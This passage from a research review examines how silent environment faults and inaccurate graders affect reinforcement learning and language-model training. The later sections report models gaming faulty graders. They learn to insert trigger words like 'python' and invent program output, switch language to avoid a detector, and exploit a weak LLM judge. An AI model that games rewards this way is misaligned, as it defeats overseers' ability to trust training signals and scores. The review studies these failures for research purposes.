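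They used the Stable-Baselines3 implementation of PPO on four simulated control tasks: Pendulum, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls) and Pusher (a seven-joint arm that pushes an object to a goal). The trainer ran several copies of the environment side by side.

Most of the faults replaced one field of a message in one of four ways:

- Zeroed: the value became zero.
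- Swapped: the value came from the neighbouring copy of the environment.
- Stale: the previous step's value arrived again.
- Rounded: the value passed through a 16-bit number format, which keeps about three significant digits.

Gou and Lu injected 16 faults into observations, actions, rewards and the last observation of an episode. They added five more, which were cutting actions to half their range, inventing an episode end, leaving out a time limit, reporting a time limit as a true ending, and skipping a step and filling in its result. Because Hopper episodes can end in a fall, they could also inject a missing ending and a fall reported as a time limit. They call all of these boundary faults, because what one side sent differs from what the other side received.

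Each fault changed a single value, 1 percent of the values it could affect, or all of them. On Pendulum, the experiment also tested rates of 0.1 and 10 percent. With three seeds for each combination, this came to 900 runs. Gou and Lu also put two faults in the trainer's own episode log. One dropped each episode's first reward, and the other recorded each episode as one step shorter than it was.

When messages arrived in the wrong order or without a reward, PlugRL raised an error within ten seconds, so these faults never reached the training data. In 12 runs on Pendulum, Gou and Lu delayed every message by up to 25 milliseconds in each direction, and all 12 ended with the same weights as runs without delay. The simulation pauses until the next action arrives, so a late message delays a step without changing its outcome. The experiments don't cover real robots, which keep moving while they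 wait.

### What the learning curve shows

Most people who train agents look first at the learning curve, the average return per episode as training goes on. Gou and Lu based two checks on this curve. The gain threshold, which they had relied on while building PlugRL, flags a run if its return rises by less than a fixed amount (500 points on Pendulum) between the start and end of training. The seed-spread check flags a run if its final return lies more than three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free runs with different seeds.

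Neither check flagged many runs at doses up to 10 percent. The gain threshold flagged at most one run in ten on any task, and the seed-spread check at most 21 percent. Even when every value was wrong, the gain threshold flagged only 33 to 48 percent of runs, depending on the task.

The kind of replacement made a large difference. The table shows the Pendulum results when a fault changed every value. The first number in each cell is how many of the three runs the gain threshold flagged, and the second is how many the seed-spread check flagged.

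| Field | Zeroed | Swapped | Stale | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Action | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Reward | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Last observation | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

Zeroed and swapped values break the link between the agent's actions and the observations or rewards it receives, so it can't learn. A stale value on Pendulum is only slightly wrong, because the pole moves little in one step. This probably doesn't carry over to an agent working in a code repository, where a single command can change a test result from fail to pass, making the previous output false.

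Reporting every time limit as a true ending also passed both checks on Pendulum in all three runs. Pardo and colleagues showed that, in theory, this fault distorts the agent's estimates of future reward. It may not have shown here because a Pendulum episode lasts 200 steps whatever the agent does, so the false endings affect good and bad behaviour alike.

Invented endings were the only fault that the gain threshold detected on Pendulum at a dose below 100 percent, but this may have been because they shortened episodes, not because the agent learned poorly. If 1 percent of steps end an episode at random, the average episode shrinks from 200 steps to about 87. The agent loses points at nearly every step, so with shorter episodes its return is higher at the start of training and has less room to rise by 500.

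The checks miss so many faults because fault-free runs already differ a lot from seed to seed. On Pendulum, one changed value moved the final return by a median of 15 points, while fault-free runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 11. On Hopper, the figures were 197 and 259. One changed value slightly alters the next update, which changes the agent's later actions, and the runs diverge. This is much like changing the seed, so the two can't be told apart from a training curve.

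### How much damage the missed faults did

A fault that doesn't show in the curve may still have harmed the agent, so Gou and Lu tested every final agent for 50 episodes in a clean environment. Of the 900 runs with a boundary fault, 728 passed both curve checks. In 723 of these, the agent scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free agents. The other five were all on Pendulum, each with a different combination of fault and dose, and Gou and Lu had too few fault-free runs to rule out rare bad seeds as the cause.

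Another 106 runs produced agents below that line, and all of them failed a curve check. Together, the two curve checks caught 106 of the 111 clearly worse agents, about 95 percent, but missed most of the faults. On these tasks, learning curves are quite good for checking whether the agent learned but poor for checking whether the environment works.

The missed faults still affected the runs. In 888 of the 900 runs, the final weights differed from those of the fault-free run with the same seed, and reward faults also changed the logged returns that researchers use to compare methods.

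Setting every reward to zero produced a perfect logged return of zero on both Pusher and Pendulum, although the Pusher agents' true returns were between −99 and −129. Both checks flagged the Pendulum runs, because the logged return never rose from zero and no fault-free run comes close to a perfect score. But a program that automatically keeps the run with the highest logged return would have picked one of the zero-reward agents.

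The 723 runs do not prove that silent faults are mostly harmless. An agent can get noticeably worse and still stay within three standard deviations. Gou and Lu also used only one algorithm and three seeds. PPO and DQN gave different results in Tambon and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that another algorithm could have been affected differently.

The rewards were also dense: the agent received one at every step. A false reward on Pendulum is one of 200 in its episode and one of about 100,000 in the whole run, so the correct ones outweigh it. When a coding agent receives only a single verdict at the end of an attempt, a false verdict is the only feedback that attempt provides for training. Gou and Lu warn that their result may not hold for sparse rewards, long episodes, replay buffers, images or real robots.

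The faults at lower doses also affected the same values at every seed, so they didn't depend on what the agent was doing. In theory, such faults should slow learning without redirecting it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faults that depend on the agent's actions, such as a sandbox that crashes whenever the agent runs the full test suite.

### Comparing two records of the same run

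Three other checks examine the run rather than its outcome. Byte identity compares the final weights with those of a fault-free run at the same seed. For the episode record, software next to the environment lists each episode's length and return, and someone later compares the list with the trainer's log. The step ledger does the same for every step.

The table shows how many runs each check caught on Pendulum, out of 63 at each dose. The last column gives the result for the two faults in the trainer's log.

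| Check | One value changed | 1% changed | Every value changed | Log faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain threshold | 0 | 3 | 27 | None |
| Seed spread | 0 | 4 | 38 | None |
| Episode record | 13 | 18 | 15 | All |
| Byte identity | 63 | 63 | 63 | None |
| Step ledger | 63 | 63 | 63 | None |

The step ledger consists of two halves. A wrapper around the environment records each observation that the environment gave, each action that it received and each result that it returned. A second wrapper on the trainer's side records what the trainer received and sent. If $E_t$ is the environment's record of step $t$ and $T_t$ is the trainer's, then there is a boundary fault at step $t$ exactly when

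$$E_t \neq T_t$$

The ledger tests this condition directly, so it has to catch every boundary fault, and Gou and Lu acknowledge that a perfect detection rate is therefore not a discovery. Their experiments tested whether the method works in practice and how much overhead it adds. The ledger caught the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they used it, on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher, and each time it identified the step and field where the first wrong value appeared. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without a boundary fault. The two wrappers added a median of 3 percent to training time on Pendulum and left the weights unchanged.

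The method also has practical limits. The records took up 150 megabytes per run on Hopper, even though that task's observations are short lists of numbers. Gou and Lu compared the halves only after training had finished, so the ledger in its present form can't be used to stop a run that is going wrong.

The ledger's main weakness is that it can't detect a reward that the environment itself computes wrongly, because the trainer receives the same wrong number that the environment sends, and $E_t = T_t$. For the same reason, it can't detect a grader that misjudges a correct patch or a simulator with faulty physics. Like the protocols for Byzantine faults, it establishes that values agree, not that they are correct. It also misses log faults, which arise after the trainer has received the correct data, so Gou and Lu recommend keeping an episode record too.

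The episode record uses far fewer resources but catches less, since the count, length and return of the recorded episodes still match the log when an observation or action is wrong. What it catches also depends on its location. Gou and Lu kept another record on the trainer's side of the connection, and it caught only the log faults, because the values it received were already wrong.

Byte identity is very sensitive but hard to use outside an experiment, because it requires a second run known to be free of faults and works only on one machine. Two machines with different builds of the physics simulator MuJoCo disagreed at the first step, by less than one part in a thousand trillion. When Gou and Lu moved the Pendulum environment to a laptop and left the trainer on a workstation, the ledger still found each of the 21 faults from a single changed value.

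Byte identity also missed 12 runs on Hopper. In each of them, the fault had changed a single observation, the last one of an episode that ended when the robot fell. Stable-Baselines3 uses the last observation only when a time limit ends the episode, so it never read the false value in these runs. The same fault would have affected a trainer that does read it, so whether a fault does damage can depend on a line of code in the trainer.

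### Silent faults in published libraries

The injected faults resemble faults in software people use. Gou and Lu list nine such faults that raised no error, including the RLlib, Tianshou, PettingZoo and SuperSuit faults in the table of fault classes above. They found several while building PlugRL, often by comparing two records or two runs, and took the others from bug reports.

Gymnasium, a widely used library that defines a common interface for environments, shows how such a fault can arise. A trainer often runs many copies of an environment at once, and their episodes end at different times, so the library resets each copy automatically after its episode ends. *The Value of Autoresetting*, a guide by Gymnasium contributor pseudo-rnd-thoughts, describes two ways of doing this. In same-step mode, the call that ends the episode also resets the copy. It returns the first observation of the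 new episode and puts the last observation of the old one in a separate field. In next-step mode, the call that ends the episode returns the last observation, and the next call ignores the agent's action and resets the copy.

A trainer written for one convention can mishandle the other. In next-step mode, the trainer has to leave out one step per episode, because that step joins the end of one episode to the start of the next and its action had no effect. In same-step mode, the trainer has to fetch the last observation from the side field whenever a time limit ends an episode. Otherwise it estimates the old episode's future rewards from the start of the new episode. Neither mistake raises an error, because the observation has the right shape in both cases.

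The convention has also changed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026), version 1.0 switched from same-step to next-step mode in October 2024. Four months later, version 1.1 added a choice between modes, after some users had asked for the old behaviour. The notes also say that many programs skipped the extra calculation that same-step mode requires, on the assumption that episodes never end at a time limit. Where that assumption is false, skipping the calculation causes the error that Pardo and colleagues described.

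Gymnasium 1.3 had a fault in its tool for recording episode statistics. Gou and Lu tested the tool with a toy environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five steps, so every episode has a return of 15. In same-step mode, the tool recorded the first episode of each copy of the environment correctly, but recorded every later one as four steps with a return of 14. The Farama Foundation, which develops Gymnasium, lists the tool as compatible with same-step mode in *Deep Dive*, its guide to the reset modes. Version 1.4 fixed the fault.

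Three of the remaining faults on the list affected only logs. CleanRL, a collection of training programs, logged no episodes under Gymnasium 1.3, although it specifies an older Gymnasium version. RLlib 2.53 logged one agent's return instead of the sum when several agents shared one model. In PlugRL, a program that followed the written specification caused the server to log a return of 0.

One fault, in a wrapper for SMACv2, a set of cooperative combat tasks based on the game StarCraft, also affected training. The trainer learned from the filler steps of dead agents as though they were real. Gou and Lu note that environments with several agents need extra conventions for agents that take turns or leave early, and that programmers can get each one wrong.

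Other faults wasted time without changing the data. In one case, the system rounded a 0.1-millisecond pause up to 1 millisecond, which made data collection 1.87 times slower. Fixing this did not change the weights. In another case, a surplus program that should have been told to stop reconnected two million times in ten minutes.

### Telemetry in language-model training

A team that trains a language model can rarely afford a second, fault-free run for comparison, so it usually relies on telemetry, the numbers the trainer reports at each update. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, tested how much telemetry reveals about faults. They injected 16 types of fault into the training of a language model on an arithmetic-style reasoning task and built a detector that compares a run's telemetry with that of healthy runs. The telemetry includes the reward, the length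 of responses, the KL divergence (how far the model has moved from its starting point) and the entropy (how varied its outputs are).

Their benchmark contains 768 faulty runs and 11 normal ones. A controller set each fault's strength and start time, and could make the fault intermittent or gradually stronger. "Easy" runs had obvious faults, and "hard" runs had weaker or more local versions of them. The table gives the detector's F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty runs detected. A perfect score is 100. Diagnosis means naming the type of fault.

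| Family | Fault types | Detection, easy / hard | Diagnosis, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated rewards, suppressed rewards, reward hacking | 87 / 75 | 96 / 53 |
| Text generation | Empty, repetitive, too short or too long responses | 75 / 73 | 89 / 43 |
| Optimisation | Exploding KL divergence, frozen updates, collapsing entropy | 98 / 76 | 96 / 49 |
| Credit assignment | Wrong value estimates, unstable advantages, misplaced delayed rewards | 53 / 71 | 88 / 39 |
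| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls, corrupted observations, wrong episode ends | 91 / 59 | 89 / 68 |

The last family, tool and environment faults, is the closest to the faults that Gou and Lu injected. The detector flagged 53 of 60 runs with obvious faults of this kind. Corrupted observations disturbed reward, KL divergence, entropy and response length at once. The detector flagged only 40 of 84 runs with weak faults, the lowest share of any family. Yet these weak faults were the easiest to identify once a run was known to be faulty. They apparently leave a distinctive pattern that is often too faint to trigger an alarm.

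These figures probably overstate how visible faults are, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs in which a program found the expected signs of the fault in the telemetry. This check would have excluded any run whose fault left no trace, as was the case in most of Gou and Lu's runs. Eleven normal runs are also too few to tell how often the detector would raise a false alarm in daily use.

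All the runs also came from one task. Zhang and colleagues tested the detector by cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the runs and testing it on the rest, so the test runs closely resembled the ones it had learned from. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026), a study of 5,542 training runs with injected faults, points out that researchers rarely test learned fault detectors on programs they have never seen. A team with a new environment would be using the detector on such a program.

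Zhang and colleagues also let a language model try to repair the faulty runs by changing the training settings. It lowered the anomaly score in 73 percent of runs with tool or environment faults, the best result for any fault family, compared with 46 percent overall. But the anomaly score measures only how unusual the telemetry looks. New training settings can't repair a tool that returns corrupted text, so the agent may still be learning from false observations after the score falls.

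Language-model training does allow one comparison of two records that takes little extra work. The server that generates the text and the trainer that learns from it both calculate the model's probability for each token, and the two results should agree. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that lowering the numerical precision of one step in the server's calculation shifted the gap between the two sets of probabilities and raised the KL divergence. On Pendulum, rounding was among the faults least likely to show in the learning curve.

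## Controlled experiments with graders that give wrong verdicts

A language model that solves a maths problem or writes a program usually gets a single verdict at the end, unlike the agents in Gou and Lu's control tasks. To test the effect of wrong verdicts, researchers choose tasks that have a correct grader, falsify some of its verdicts during training, and then score the trained model with the correct grader.

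The results of these experiments range from no measurable loss to complete collapse, and the share of wrong verdicts explains little of this range. The results depend more on whether the grader would repeat its wrong verdict on the same answer, and on whether a single habit earns the agent false rewards on every task.

### Verdicts flipped at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the grader's verdicts on a random share of questions. With 40 percent of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent when every verdict was correct. Training collapsed only at 50 percent, where a verdict carries no information.

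Theory predicts that learning continues at 40 percent, because Youden's index is still positive (0.2), but much more slowly. Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests why so little of this slowdown appeared. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases, such as "first, I need to", without checking the answer, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21 percent. Most of the rise from 5 percent therefore came from skills the model already had, which took very little information to bring out. The phrase reward stopped working later in the run, when the model rechecked its reasoning so often that it ran out of space before answering.

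Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random grading errors on short Python problems with unit tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites this study as finding that training tolerates error rates of up to 15 percent, and the study's revised version gives a slightly wider range. For the model Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean result at every tested error rate up to 20 percent, and was 2 points lower at 30 percent. The best score fell by 8 points at 40 percent and by 30 points at 50 percent. Small losses are hard to rule out with only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At a 20 percent error rate, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

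These figures come from reversing the verdicts on all 16 attempts at a problem together. That turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of each attempt's advantage but leaves its size alone. If it happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'_i] = (1-2\epsilon)\,A_i$$

so at a rate of 10 percent the agent still gets 80 percent of the correct signal on average.

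Lv and colleagues also reversed whole questions, because they expected that reversing single attempts would only slow learning. But in the comparison by Plesner and colleagues, reversing single attempts gave lower scores than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10 percent, Qwen3 8B finished with a score of 0.883 when whole groups were reversed and 0.863 when single attempts were. GLM4 9B finished with 0.895 and 0.835. Both models scored 0.884 with correct verdicts. Several of these settings had only one or two runs, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Suppose all 16 attempts in a group are correct. If the grader rejects all of them, the rewards are equal, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from the group. If it rejects one, that correct program becomes the group's only failure and gets an advantage of nearly −4.

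Other researchers try to correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects the answer 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. They describe a grader by its false-positive and false-negative rates, and use these to make the reward correct on average. The standard correction of this kind is

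$$\hat r = \frac{r-\delta_{FP}}{1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}}$$

which averages 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels both the subtraction and the division in this formula. Egashira and colleagues accordingly describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains from a related method, of up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. Neither method can tell which particular verdicts were wrong.

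### Answer keys that are wrong every time

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that even useless rewards can improve a model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with randomly assigned rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. When trained on answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong, it came within 5 points of the model trained on correct keys.

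Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those keys, which were supposedly wrong answers from the model itself. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some keys were the right answer in a different notation. They cleaned the set using a symbolic checker, GPT-5 Pro and manual inspection. This removed 16.4 percent of the keys and left 12,769 problems with wrong ones.

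Training on these problems lowered scores by 9 points on MATH-500 and by 8.5 to 10 points on two groups of competition problems, compared with training on correct keys. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent.

This does not contradict the results on random flips, because a wrong key causes a different kind of error. The grader rejects every correct attempt at that question and accepts the same wrong answer each time, so Youden's index for the question is zero or negative, however high the average is across all questions. The wrong keys in this experiment were also easy to match because they came from the model's own mistakes. The model's average reward during training was 149 percent higher with these keys than with correct ones.

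*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the related point that a label affects training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as labels, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model, even though a label the model never matches should only make the question useless for training. The drop may have happened because GRPO gives a single accidental match among 16 attempts an advantage of nearly +4, however bad the reasoning behind it.

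Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO with half of the keys wrong. One version used one of Cai and colleagues' corrections and was given the true error rates. None was consistently better than plain GRPO with the same keys, and all scored 3 to 7 points lower than plain GRPO trained with correct keys.

The researchers found similar losses with real human mistakes. They identified and corrected 372 faulty entries in a sample of 600 database questions from the BIRD dataset. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, learned to write and refine database queries over several turns. Training on the original entries left them 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than training on the corrected ones. This is one of the few experiments in which the model acts over several turns, and the losses were at least as large as in the simpler maths tasks.

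*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found less harm from moderate error rates. It replaced up to 30 percent of the correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and in most settings test results stayed close to those from training with only correct keys. The outcome depended on the model, though. On maths problems, Llama's training reward was nearly the same whatever the share of wrong keys, which suggests that it was memorising them.

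The effect of useless rewards also depends on the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that they did not meaningfully improve Llama on maths, or either Llama or Qwen on difficult logic puzzles. It concludes that such rewards help only where the model is already strong at the task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* attributes Shao and colleagues' gains to a bias in how GRPO limits large updates. Under either explanation, a rising score under random rewards is poor evidence that the grader's accuracy doesn't matter.

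### Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues designed grading errors that depend on what the model writes. Their task was arithmetic with three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly and generate new ones without limit, so no model trained on the same sum twice. In the main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B each trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, making four attempts at each of 64 sums per step.

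They then added one type of error at a time to the correct grader. The table shows percent accuracy on 500 new sums after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6 and OLMo 16.2.

| Error in the grader | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | – |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
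| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 | Delay |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a certain formatting symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
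| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind normal training but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off too low, and in a collapse, it falls. "Delay" is a generous label for OLMo's result when the grader rejects half of its correct answers, because accuracy was still 13.5 points behind normal training after 500 steps.

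Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

When the grader gave systematic false positives, the models learned to make the errors it accepted. A grader that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All four attempts at a sum then usually got the same reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, and learning stalled. Some false positives are harder to exploit. When the grader accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths, the models mostly failed to hit the range reliably, and learning was usually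 just delayed.

The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the same grading error can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python", so that trigger did it no harm. When the grader accepted near misses, this model collapsed at most tolerances, while the other two only plateaued.

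Plesner and colleagues saw something similar with a more realistic grader. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a large judge, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. With a small judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90 percent of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the small judge accepted were wrong. The small-judge result looks like an agent exploiting its grader, although one run per judge isn't enough to establish that.

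### Conditional advantage: "Certainly" and "python"

The trigger words "Certainly" and "python" earned exactly the same reward, but "Certainly" stopped the models' progress, while "python" destroyed the skill they already had. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models wrote along with each word. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. One such output was about −33.05 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

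To measure the difference, they defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*_k$ is the advantage that the $k$-th of them would get from a correct grader. If two of four attempts at a sum are correct, the correct ones have a true advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A trigger that occurs in both correct attempts and one wrong attempt then has a conditional advantage of $(1+1-1)/3$, or about 0.33. Outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average when this value is positive and worse when it is negative.

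They tested the measure in 51 training runs, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. All the phrases had appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
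| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, because the model learned to use them while still doing arithmetic. The other two phrases had almost the same negative conditional advantage as each other but opposite results. "Reason step by" was common enough for the model to learn early that it was rewarded, and the model eventually repeated its instructions without answering. The model stopped using "Let me verify", and training went about as well as with a correct grader.

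The initial frequency probably matters because a trigger helps the agent most early in training. A phrase that guarantees the reward earns five times as much as an honest attempt when the agent gets one sum in five right, but only slightly more when it gets nine in ten right. A rare phrase may not come up often enough in the early steps for the agent to learn it.

Researchers can estimate conditional advantage before training from a sample of outputs that someone has checked properly, but they can't calculate it from the faulty grader's own verdicts. Egashira and colleagues used a sample of 9,216 outputs. Knowing which triggers to look for is harder than making the estimate.

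### One-sided errors and occasional correct verdicts

A grader that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers accepted by the grader that allowed near misses, so that it accepted only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The new grader made fewer errors at first because it accepted only some of the wrong answers that the old one had. Yet both models ended up worse than with the old grader, especially OLMo.

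Suppose the correct answer is 100. If a grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, an agent doesn't need to be precise, but one that calculates imprecisely still does best by aiming for 100. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, the imprecise agent does better by aiming for 105, which is slightly wrong, because when it aims for 100 it loses its reward whenever its answer is slightly too low.

The effect of a trigger also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" earned a false reward only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50 percent the models stopped exploiting the word, and learning was close to normal.

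Egashira and colleagues then used the correct grader for some of the training steps. Using it in every tenth step repaired most of the damage when the faulty grader had caused a plateau, but only postponed a collapse. Preventing the collapse required the correct grader in every second step.

The repair mostly left the bad habit in place, and the models learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then rewarded every attempt equally, so the models learned only from the steps with the correct grader. Combining the two works for "Certainly", which doesn't interfere with the sum, but is much harder for "python", where the habit replaces the calculation.

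### False positives in a real test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines errors that occur naturally in programming tests, unlike the artificial trigger words. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per problem. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems with each set of tests, using five seeds and 400 steps. It was preregistered, meaning that the main hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data existed.

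On new problems, the model trained with the original tests scored 0.20 points lower than the one trained with the extra tests. The upper 95 percent bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. Two other small models gave similar results.

The original tests rewarded many wrong programs. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests found that about 48 percent, weighted by how often they occurred, were wrong. The rest failed because of problems with the extra tests. For the two other models, the shares were 45 and 63 percent. The false rewards made the training score about 8 points too high, with no matching change in ability on new problems.

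These errors, like wrong answer keys, recur every time, but the model showed no sign of learning to exploit them. The rate of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow, even in a follow-up run twice as long. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Unlike "Certainly", which worked on every sum, a wrong program that passes three tests on one problem is useless on the next, so the model had no general habit to learn.

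The result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable agent might find a trick that works across problems. The study also tested a way to find vulnerable problems before training that takes little compute. It sampled 16 solutions per problem and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The problems with flagged solutions were largely the ones where false rewards later occurred (a rank correlation of 0.80). This method helps locate false rewards but doesn't predict how much damage they will do.

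### False positives or false negatives

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, concluded that false negatives hurt sooner than false positives. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level maths problems, varying both error rates from 0 to 50 percent and using 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. They fitted an equation to each model's final accuracy. For the larger model, the equation predicts the highest accuracy when the grader gives no false negatives and about 30 percent false positives, which is higher than it predicts for a perfect grader.

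The equations don't support this conclusion very well. The one for the larger model also predicts that a grader with 27 percent false negatives and no false positives beats a perfect one by nearly as much. The one for the smaller model predicts that a 30 percent rate of false positives lowers accuracy by about 6 points, and the same rate of false negatives by about 2. The apparent benefit of errors may come from the shape of the equation. Accuracy falls steeply where both rates approach 50 percent, and a simple curve that follows this drop can easily overestimate accuracy elsewhere. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they themselves advise caution about the supposed optimum.

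Rad and colleagues concluded the opposite, that false positives are often more damaging than false negatives at the same Youden's index. The asymmetric experiment by Plesner and colleagues can't settle the question, because they applied the two kinds of error to whole groups of attempts. Under that design, swapping the false positive and false negative rates doesn't change the distribution of GRPO's advantages, apart from a minor effect of a formatting penalty.

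For random errors, both sides could be right at different stages of training. In Rad and colleagues' equation, false positives slow learning more while the agent fails most of its tasks, and false negatives slow it more once the agent solves most of them. This is because false positives affect only wrong attempts, which are more common early on, while false negatives affect only correct ones, which are more common later. For example, a grader that rejects half of all correct attempts and one that accepts half of all wrong attempts are equally harmful when the agent solves half of its tasks. When it solves 90 percent, it learns more than twice as fast with the grader that accepts wrong attempts.

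This fits Rad and colleagues' runs, which started at low accuracy, and some of Egashira and colleagues' results. OLMo scored above 90 percent with a correct grader, and at error rates of 50 percent it did worse with random false negatives than with random false positives. Qwen, which improved less, did slightly worse with false positives.

The equation assumes large groups, and small groups reduce the early advantage of false negatives. *TinyV* (2025) found that false negatives increase the number of groups in which every attempt scores zero, mostly early in training. GRPO learns nothing from these groups. With eight attempts per group and a 20 percent success rate, a correct grader gives no reward in 17 percent of groups, while a grader that rejects half of the correct attempts gives none in 43 percent.

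In these experiments, systematic false positives were clearly worse than systematic false negatives. During training, an agent moves away from behaviour that causes false negatives and towards behaviour that causes false positives, so false negatives tend to become rarer and false positives more common.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict much less when the experiments are grouped by how the grader's errors are distributed. Performance drops are given in points of accuracy or test score relative to training with a correct grader. Because the benchmarks differ, only the order of magnitude is comparable.

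| How the errors fall | What the agent can learn from them | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on all attempts at a problem together (Plesner and colleagues) | Nothing | About 2 at a rate of 30% |
| At random, on single attempts (Plesner and colleagues) | Nothing | 2 to 5 at a rate of 10% |
| A wrong answer key for a given question (Zhu and Kang) | The wrong answer to that question | 1.5 with 10% wrong keys, 9.8 with 100% |
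| Weak tests for a given problem (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) | A wrong program for that problem | 0.2 |
| One trigger that works on every question (Egashira and colleagues) | A general habit | 16 to 92 |

Weak tests and wrong answer keys both give persistent errors, but weak tests still accept most correct programs, while a wrong key rejects every correct answer to its question. This probably explains much of the difference in how much they harm learning.

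Training length explains only part of the difference between these results. The runs with trigger words and those with weak tests were about equally long, and the models had learned to exploit near misses within 50 steps. Length matters more in judging random errors, because a delay in learning can look like a lasting loss if the run stops early. Stopping early can also hide a failure. If Lv and colleagues had stopped at the peak, rewarding phrases would have looked almost as good as checking answers.

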